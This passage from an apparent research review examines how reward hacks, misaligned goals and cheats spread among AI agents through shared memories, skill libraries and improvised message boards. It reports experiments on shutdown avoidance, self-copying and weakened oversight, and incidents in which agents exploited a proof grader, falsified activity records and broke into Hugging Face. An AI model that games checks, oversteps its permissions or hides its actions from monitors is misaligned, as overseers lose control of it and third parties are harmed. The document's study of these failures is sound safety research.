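These results are consistent with the harmless control in the study by Mao and colleagues, where agents rarely did harm in the new session. That session contained only harmless requests, so an agent needed a specific bad procedure to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues instead measured whether agents complied with harmful requests. Experience from ordinary work seems to make agents more willing to do what they are asked, which is dangerous mainly when the request is harmful.

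This creates a problem for libraries that keep only successes. If an agent correctly refuses a task, the library may discard the record because the task wasn't completed. Zhao and colleagues found that keeping records of refusals limited the loss of safety but also made agents refuse harmless requests. A library could instead save the condition that justified the refusal, so later agents could check whether it applies.

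### Strategies that please the score

The second danger that Shao and colleagues studied is closer to reward hacking. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent answered a new request using a memory of past actions and the feedback they had received. The researchers wrote the feedback so that a shortcut appeared to work well. In one medical case, the record favoured reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

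In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the action with the better record at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. When the prompt described the memories as references rather than rules, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

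In these cases Shao and colleagues supplied the bad lesson, but they also ran a simulation in which an agent learned one from feedback. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and they tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, its habit of offering refunds began when it granted one unreasonable request and received a high rating. Monitoring for gradual decline might miss this kind of change, because the agent's safety had declined little before the event that caused it.

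Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, repeated the test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. With the misleading memory, ten of the models gave unsafe answers in 90% to 100% of the customer-service cases. Without it, nine of those ten gave none. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, with or without the memory. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers in every customer-service case and half of the medical ones, but in none of the financial ones.

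The sales cases are weaker evidence. The same ten models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of them even without memories, so something about the cases must have encouraged the behaviour. Each area also seems to have had only about ten cases. Telling the agent to be careful with its memories reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100% to zero but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder.

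*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the test to evaluate small open models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated. Before self-training, the models followed the misleading memories in roughly 27% to 46% of cases. Self-training raised the rate to between 66% and 71% for two of the models, and feedback from an outside supervisor lowered it again. These changes were in the models' weights, so they don't show what a shared store does. They do suggest that the same misleading memory could affect two companies' similar models quite differently, depending on how each company had trained its model.

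### Goals that one agent leaves for another

In the experiments described so far, agents learned from their own actions. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied whether an agent with a bad goal can pass it to an agent that doesn't have it. This tests the worry about influence-seeking strategies more directly, since their 20 scenarios include avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources and weakening oversight, along with reward hacking and deceiving a user.

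Each scenario has two sessions. In the first, an agent has a goal that its operator wouldn't approve, but it lacks the permission, tool or opportunity to act on it. It can write notes to a persistent memory. In the second, a new agent receives that memory along with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, and the harmful action is now possible. Das and colleagues counted a success only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second one carried it out.

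In one scenario, a bank's fraud desk reviews an account that looks suspicious. The file shows that the customer recently moved abroad, though, and the desk's rules call for an investigation. When the first agent had no bad goal, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared the customer in the second session and never froze the account in eight trials. When the first agent had a bad goal, the second agent froze the account and reported the innocent customer in seven of eight trials.

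The researchers used two versions of the first agent's standing instructions to give it the goal. One stated the goal openly and sometimes hinted that the agent should preserve it for later sessions. The other described only the agent's values and habits, such as a belief that its users depend on its continued operation. A judge model rejected any values-only instructions that told the agent to pursue the goal or write it to memory.

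Averaged over ten models, transmission succeeded in 58% of runs when the first agent had an explicit goal and in 18% when it had only values. An eleventh model, Claude Fable 5, also passed on goals, but Das and colleagues left it out of the averages because the provider's filters blocked most of its scenarios. In the control runs, where the first agent had ordinary instructions, no second agent carried out the harmful action.

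Transmission rates varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 5 transmitting explicit goals in 21% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. With values only, rates ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Transmission was less common in scenarios where the target action was plainly harmful than in those where it was merely wrong in context (48% versus 68% with explicit goals, and 14% versus 22% with values only).

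Neither average is an estimate of how often this would happen in deployment, because for each model and scenario an automated search tried many versions of the instructions and kept the one that worked best. Even the values-only instructions could come close to suggesting the behaviour; one described an agent that keeps notes about its environment because it expects to meet similar ones again. Das and colleagues claim only that transmission can happen. They also caution that a goal acquired in training might affect behaviour differently from one given in a prompt.

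### Persistence and passage to stronger models

Das and colleagues tested whether a note loses its effect as other notes accumulate around it. In ten pairings of a model with a scenario, they put up to 100 sessions of unrelated work between the agent that wrote the note and the agent that read it. The extra sessions added many notes to the memory in eight pairings, and in five of those the goal kept nearly its full effect through all 100 sessions. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, the second agent still took the harmful action almost every time after the memory had grown by about 58 kilobytes.

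The three failures were the scenarios with the most serious harm. In one, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, after which agents stopped acting on the goal. In another, the first agent to read the note checked it against the environment and marked it as inconsistent or planted. In the third, no agent openly rejected the note, but its effect faded as the memory filled up. These cases support the earlier argument that many honest readers can protect a store, at least when a note's goal is obviously dangerous. Notes that sounded like ordinary working practice got less scrutiny.

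The sessions in between could add notes but not delete them, so the experiment left out routine clean-up. It also tested how long one original note survived. If agents repeatedly rewrite one another's entries, a store might preserve a goal less faithfully, as happened with many of the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced.

Weaker models could also pass goals to stronger ones. In one scenario, the harmful action was for the agent to copy itself to an outside computer. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in one of eight trials when an earlier GPT-5.6 Sol session had written the memory, and in five of eight when the much smaller GPT-5 Mini had written it. In another scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful actions rose from two of eight trials to all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written the memory.

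In most cases like these, the stronger model acted on the bad goal nearly every time the researchers placed it directly in the memory. Its reluctance to write such a note had protected it before, but a mixed store removes that protection because a weaker model can write the note. However, in about half of the pairs, the new reader followed the goal less often than the model that had written it.

The second agents often followed the note without much judgement. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of trials when the situation suited it, and in 32% when it didn't, for example because a permission was still missing. An attempt that fails for that reason leaves a trace that a monitor could catch. But users would often miss a successful attempt, because nothing in the agent's visible output revealed the harmful action in 53% of the runs with explicit goals where it succeeded.

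The defences that Das and colleagues tested reduced transmission without ending it.

### From one agent's store to a store with many users

None of these main experiments placed a bad strategy in a store that many real users share. Applying the results to such a store requires several assumptions, which depend on where the bad strategy came from.

The main assumption in Mao and colleagues' skill experiments is that the attacker can write to the library that everyone else reads. The attacker set half of the tasks from which the agents learned. In a company with thousands of users, malicious sessions would be a much smaller share, and a library that compared many people's experience might reject the attacker's version. However, SkillClaw groups sessions by the skill they used, so an attacker could still supply most of the evidence for a skill that only a handful of people use, such as one for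 configuring a certain database.

The experiment's library also held only skills learned in one short episode, so agents had few others to retrieve instead of an unsafe one. In a large library, they would probably retrieve the unsafe skill for a much smaller share of tasks, but they would also do many more tasks. Suppose a company's agents do 50,000 tasks a month and retrieve the unsafe skill in 0.2% of them, or 100 tasks. With EvoSkill, AutoSkill and SkillsVote in Claude Code, the rate of harm was roughly 40% to 50% of the rate of unsafe retrieval. At that ratio, the company would have 40 to 50 harmful tasks a month.

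For strategies that raise a score without serving its purpose, the ratings in a shared store are assumed to miss the same harm. Customers who receive unjustified refunds will rate the service highly in any deployment, while the business that pays for the refunds gives no rating. Sharing would also spread such strategies faster. The simulated agent needed more than 50 conversations before one misleading success changed its behaviour, but agents that handle thousands of conversations a day could meet such a case within minutes, and all of them would read the resulting lesson. A larger store would also contain more contrary evidence, such as refunds that a manager later reversed, provided that someone linked those corrections to the original entries.

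The loss of refusals requires the fewest assumptions, because nobody has to add anything harmful. The shared store only has to consist mostly of successful procedures, as many do, and agents have to read several at a time. It is less clear how large the effect would be with carefully edited skills, because Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used lessons that agents had written for themselves.

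The results on goals are the hardest to extend. The memory in those experiments loaded automatically at the start of every session, whereas an agent opens a skill only when its description fits the task. Many of the goals also concerned one particular place, such as a certain team's wiki, and would mean nothing to agents elsewhere. Goals such as weakening a common monitoring tool could spread further. Das and colleagues measured whether the second agent acted on the goal, but not whether it wrote the goal down for a third. The 18% and 58% are therefore not propagation factors, and a goal that passes easily from one agent to the next could still die out. However, they cite *Memory Contagion* (2026), a shared-memory experiment in which a bias that entered in one session reached later agents even when the memory kept every detail.

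Shared stores might also attract attackers. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that a single compromised agent could spread harmful knowledge through a shared memory.

### Conventions that fit one user and not another

A saved convention can cause harm without any attacker or bad goal when it reaches someone with different needs. The label-based episodes in the study by Mao and colleagues resemble this case, but the original procedures were malicious, so the results can't show how often conventions saved in good faith cause harm.

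An agent in the study by Shao and colleagues exposed private data by reusing a tool outside its domain, with no malice involved. The tool searched customer records for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent used it to anonymise medical data, it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The list had been reasonable for customer records, but the tool contained no information about where it would be inadequate.

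They also tested this kind of reuse more systematically, with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one that unpacks compressed files. The second was similar but involved a possible security risk, such as a file built to overwrite something important. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes a sound tool needed a check that the agent left out.

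When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated this test on newer models, failure rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading memory, failed in 40% of cases. Resisting a bad lesson about what users want apparently doesn't help an agent notice that its own code is unsafe in a new setting. In a shared library, the person who receives a tool may know even less about its limits than the agent that made it, since that agent could at least have noted what the tool was for.

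A direct test of carry-over between users would use two groups of honest users with different but legitimate conventions. One group might allow automatic deletion of old files, while the other must keep them for legal reasons. Agents would learn from the first group and then serve the second, once with a shared library and once with separate ones. Comparing mistakes and finished tasks across the two runs would show the harm and benefit of sharing.

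Caution can move between agents in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files that held their own standing instructions. The researchers then gave the revised file of one agent, which ran on MiniMax-M2.1, to agents on four models, including MiniMax-M2.1, and tested them with 30 web pages that contained hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against all four. The success rate fell most for Qwen3-32B, from 53.3% to 33.3%, while only one fewer attack succeeded against the larger Qwen3 model.

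The content of the network probably explains the result. Of its 100 most popular posts at the time, 34 discussed safety awareness, so the agent had spent two days reading warnings about attacks. The test covered only one file, and an agent on a network where popular posts praised shortcuts might have written a very different one.

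## What was observed when groups of agents shared discoveries

In most of the experiments, researchers supplied the cheat, goal or attacker at the start. In 2026, several large groups of agents found their own shortcuts and shared them, in runs not designed to study cheating.

### One hundred agents and a library of proofs

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that these ranged from simple problems to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

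The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Only the grader enforced the ban on cheating. Each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an agent that finished second got nothing.

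The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then ran into a bug in the grader, which cut off answers that contained nested brackets. The agent got around this by giving its answer a name and submitting the name, which may have been harmless. But it then noticed a much larger flaw that let a submission change what the symbols in a theorem meant, so that a hard conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. Prover-theta saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. By 12:43, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

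The trick for getting false proofs past the grader went through all five steps of spreading in under half an hour. Prover-theta's false proofs entered the library automatically because they passed the grader. Other agents opened them to learn good technique, worked out why they passed, and wrote the method into their own reference files. Later, agents also shared it in direct messages.

If all 34 late proofs used the trick, false proofs made up 48% of a library that had contained none at 12:15. The remaining problems were presumably the hardest, and Hu and colleagues' formula predicts that cheats spread most easily on hard tasks. Each false proof also closed its problem, which kept later honest proofs of that problem out of the library.

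DeepMind's researchers sorted the 100 agents into four groups. Nine were exploiters, who ignored the rules, and five were converts, who cheated after first hesitating or refusing. Another 24 refused to cheat and protested, and 62 never noticed what was happening. Only 38 agents knew about the trick, and 14 of them (37%) used it. The other 62 never had to decide whether to cheat, so they don't count as having resisted. In a longer run with more problems, many of them would probably have found out about the trick.

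The reasoning of agents that switched to false proofs shows that they were influenced both by seeing such proofs accepted and by competition. One agent saw that its peers had submitted false proofs without consequences and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest proofs after repeatedly losing a problem they were working on to an agent that had spent a fraction of the effort.

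The agents that objected did so in several ways. Prover-beta audited the library, told three other agents that the proofs contained no real mathematics, and announced that it would prove nothing more until somebody restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with a test file but declined to exploit it, warned everyone on the public board, and then quit. Several objectors and some of the agents that had cheated proposed technical fixes.

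None of this stopped the cheating, which ended only when the problems ran out. The agents sent bug reports to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read the reports until the run was over. The agents themselves couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. The bad entry had about two dozen honest readers and they reported it, as optimists about shared stores would expect. But the reports could only help if they reached someone with the power to act.

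The researchers concluded that a shared library is a commons and needs rules, graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes. They regard patching the grader as a race in which cheating agents have the advantage. The Next Web adds that cutting off communication would only have removed the audit, because the agents that protested had learned of the fraud through the same channels. That seems too strong, because without a library each agent would have had to discover the flaw by itself, which would probably have slowed the cheating. The run had no isolated agents for comparison, so the size of any slowdown is unknown.

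### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents' methods spread.

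The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have been isolated from one another. Some noticed that all the agents used the same internal software service. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used that service to leave a message asking for ideas.

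Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to cheat on any task by calculating its flag, and another agent later confirmed the method against a real flag. But the agents on the board thought they couldn't use it. They had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI had no such check, so submitting the calculated flag would have been enough.

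This false belief spread along with the cheat. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, in case the scorer later found it in their records. Over the next few days, agents on the board put much of their effort into making cheats look legitimate, which led some to look for information about the scorer outside OpenAI.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The agent that started the board posted its notes for the newcomer in a file and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. In Vaid's experiments, handover notes did little to make agents more willing to cheat on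 a new problem, but this newcomer had the same problem and could use everything in the file.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 agents joined in all. Most runs ended abruptly early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

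METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't check the classifications closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task and only hoped to find something useful to share.

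### What made some methods catch on

The same board suggests why some discoveries spread and others didn't. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to falsify parts of their own activity records before another agent posted reusable code for doing it. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had tried such a technique. One of the earlier discoverers stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and the other two don't seem to have published code with instructions. METR suggests this may be why their methods didn't spread, although its reconstructed timestamps could be wrong. Skills also package methods with instructions for reuse, so a good skill format may help harmful methods spread as much as useful ones.

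Agents also invented the same things independently. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent inspected someone else's new mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. If METR had counted mailboxes without reading the agents' reasoning, it could have mistaken repeated invention for copying.

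Erasing a shared store of messages didn't stop agents from creating another. In June, agents had been leaving each other messages on the same software service. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased those messages. Within about two days, new agents had built two more message boards.

Some conventions outlasted the agents that invented them. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name, and the agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents published keys for these signatures. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice. The signatures were a simple form of provenance, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

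Agents contributed to the board even when doing so was against their own interest. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment whose results only others could use, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to. METR did not notice any agents that used others' findings while working only for themselves. Rogers' model of copying predicts too little testing because testers bear the burden alone, but these agents often bore it willingly. This behavior helped the group discover more, including more ways to cheat.

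Objections were rare and had little effect. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one decided not to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, and complied when another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

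### What the investigators could not establish

METR studied only agents that had found the board. The 90% participation rate therefore doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, most of which never joined the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have been unusually open to the attack before they read any messages, and nobody has measured what similar agents would have done without reading them.

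Why the agents deferred to one another is also unknown. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but the agreed scope did not include investigating that, how the behaviour arose during training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR couldn't run the main model itself, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

The agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped or distracted them. METR also doesn't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, or whether they would otherwise have succeeded in cheating.

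METR based its early conclusions on about 285 transcripts, which it later found covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. When it received a fuller set, it picked 100 messages at random and could trace all but one to an agent whose transcript it had. The fuller set was too large for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse it. METR found that the model made mistakes and was often biased in favour of the agent it was analysing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted.

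### The library and the board compared

DeepMind's researchers designed their library for sharing results, while OpenAI's agents improvised their board in a setting where they weren't supposed to communicate.

| | DeepMind's library | The OpenAI agents' board |
|---|---|---|
| Who could add something | Any agent whose proof passed the grader | Any agent that found the board |
| Who checked it | The grader | Nobody in charge, though agents often tried out one another's methods |
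| What was rewarded | The first accepted proof of each problem | Passing one's own task, with no reward for posting |
| Who could remove it | None of the agents | No agent succeeded, as far as METR could tell |
| How participants related | As collaborators who also competed for problems | Mostly as helpers with separate tasks |

The official check didn't keep false proofs out of the library, and it may have made matters worse, because a false proof in the library looked as if the organisers had approved it. On the board, other agents often tested a method before it became popular, which weeded out some claims that didn't work. But they were testing whether a method worked, so a cheat that worked would pass.

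Cheats spread among both DeepMind's and OpenAI's agents, even though the two groups had almost opposite rewards. Competition pushed some of DeepMind's agents to cheat because they lost every problem that another agent took. OpenAI's agents lost nothing when a peer succeeded, so they had little reason to keep a discovery secret. Removing competition might therefore reduce the pressure to cheat while also making agents more likely to share what they discover.

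The two groups differed most in how many agents objected. In DeepMind's run, 24% of the agents protested, whereas hardly any of OpenAI's agents did. DeepMind had given its agents a place to send complaints, and some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they had no way to reach a human. But the groups also ran mostly on different models, and hacking was already part of the OpenAI agents' assigned work, so it is unclear which difference mattered. DeepMind's result suggests that shared stores should include a simple way for agents to report an entry, and that someone should read the reports.

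### Summaries that pass on wrong assumptions

An agent can also inherit a mistake from its own earlier work. When a session becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. This step, called compaction, resembles a handover to a new agent, because the agent can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out.

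Such summaries seem to have mattered in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine test of hacking skills took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

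In that test, an agent's unsanctioned aim persisted through several rounds of compaction, and the summaries may have carried incorrect assumptions forward. For example, a summary might state that a website belongs to the exercise when the agent had only guessed this. After compaction, the agent no longer sees the reasoning behind the guess and may treat it as fact. This explanation is plausible, but showing that the summaries caused the behaviour would require continuing the same sessions from corrected summaries.

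The mistaken belief about OpenAI's scorer spread in a similar way. The agents had inferred it from a paper, and the agent that founded the board passed it to its successor as fact. If a note separated what an agent observed from what it inferred, the next reader could check the weaker claims. In a skill library, many agents could inherit the same mistake at once.

AISI's agents also shared work across runs that were meant to be separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Agents can thus use a public repository as a shared store even when the testers haven't provided one.

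### How much weight the cases can bear

Unlike most of the controlled experiments, these cases show that agents can invent a harmful method, share it and adopt it from one another without a researcher or an attacker arranging any of those steps. Nobody planted the trick in DeepMind's library or told OpenAI's agents to start a board. DeepMind's trick also spread so quickly that a person who checked the library once a day would have missed the whole episode.

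The cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred across independent runs of DeepMind's experiment, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke, but the article doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of cheating in each. The Hugging Face incident was a single episode in which 1,200 agents influenced one another, so they can't be counted as 1,200 separate observations.

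Neither case had a control group. In DeepMind's run, several agents might have found the flaw independently once the easier problems were gone. In OpenAI's, agents repeatedly invented boards and mailboxes, which shows that similar agents in the same position often think of the same thing. METR had the agents' written reasoning, so it could trace particular ideas from message to reader. That is better evidence of spread than a rising count, but it doesn't show how many agents would have cheated in isolation.

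The test conditions also made misbehavior more likely. OpenAI switched off some monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, and AISI disabled some safety filters and allowed access to the open internet. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Agents doing ordinary office work would usually have tasks that can be completed and more safeguards. DeepMind's agents, however, had conventional tools, an explicit ban on cheating and a flawed grader, and a company could easily reproduce that combination by accident.

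Reports of incidents are selective as well. A run in which agents share a library and behave well is rarely reported, and one in which they cheat quietly may never be discovered. Clark describes an incident from June 2026 that outside researchers discovered. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and ways around their restrictions during a web-search task. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for deciding when and how to disclose such cases. Public incidents therefore can't establish how common the problem is, and they could overstate or understate it.

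### Skill libraries in ordinary use

None of these incidents took place in a skill library that a company or the public uses for everyday work. DeepMind's library existed for one research project, and OpenAI's agents built their board during a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation discusses a prominent case outside testing, in which a hacking group used Claude agents for espionage. But people planned the strategy and divided it among the agents, so it isn't an example of one agent's lesson spreading to others.

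This kind of spread could be hard to recognise in ordinary use. A company that discovers hundreds of skipped tests might blame careless programmers, and if it traced the habit to a popular skill, it might correct the skill without telling anyone. To document the spread, somebody would need to know which agent wrote the skill or memory and which agents loaded it, then compare how those agents handled similar tasks before and after they loaded it. DeepMind's run was unusually easy to reconstruct because every accepted proof was visible to everyone and the episode ended within an hour and a half.
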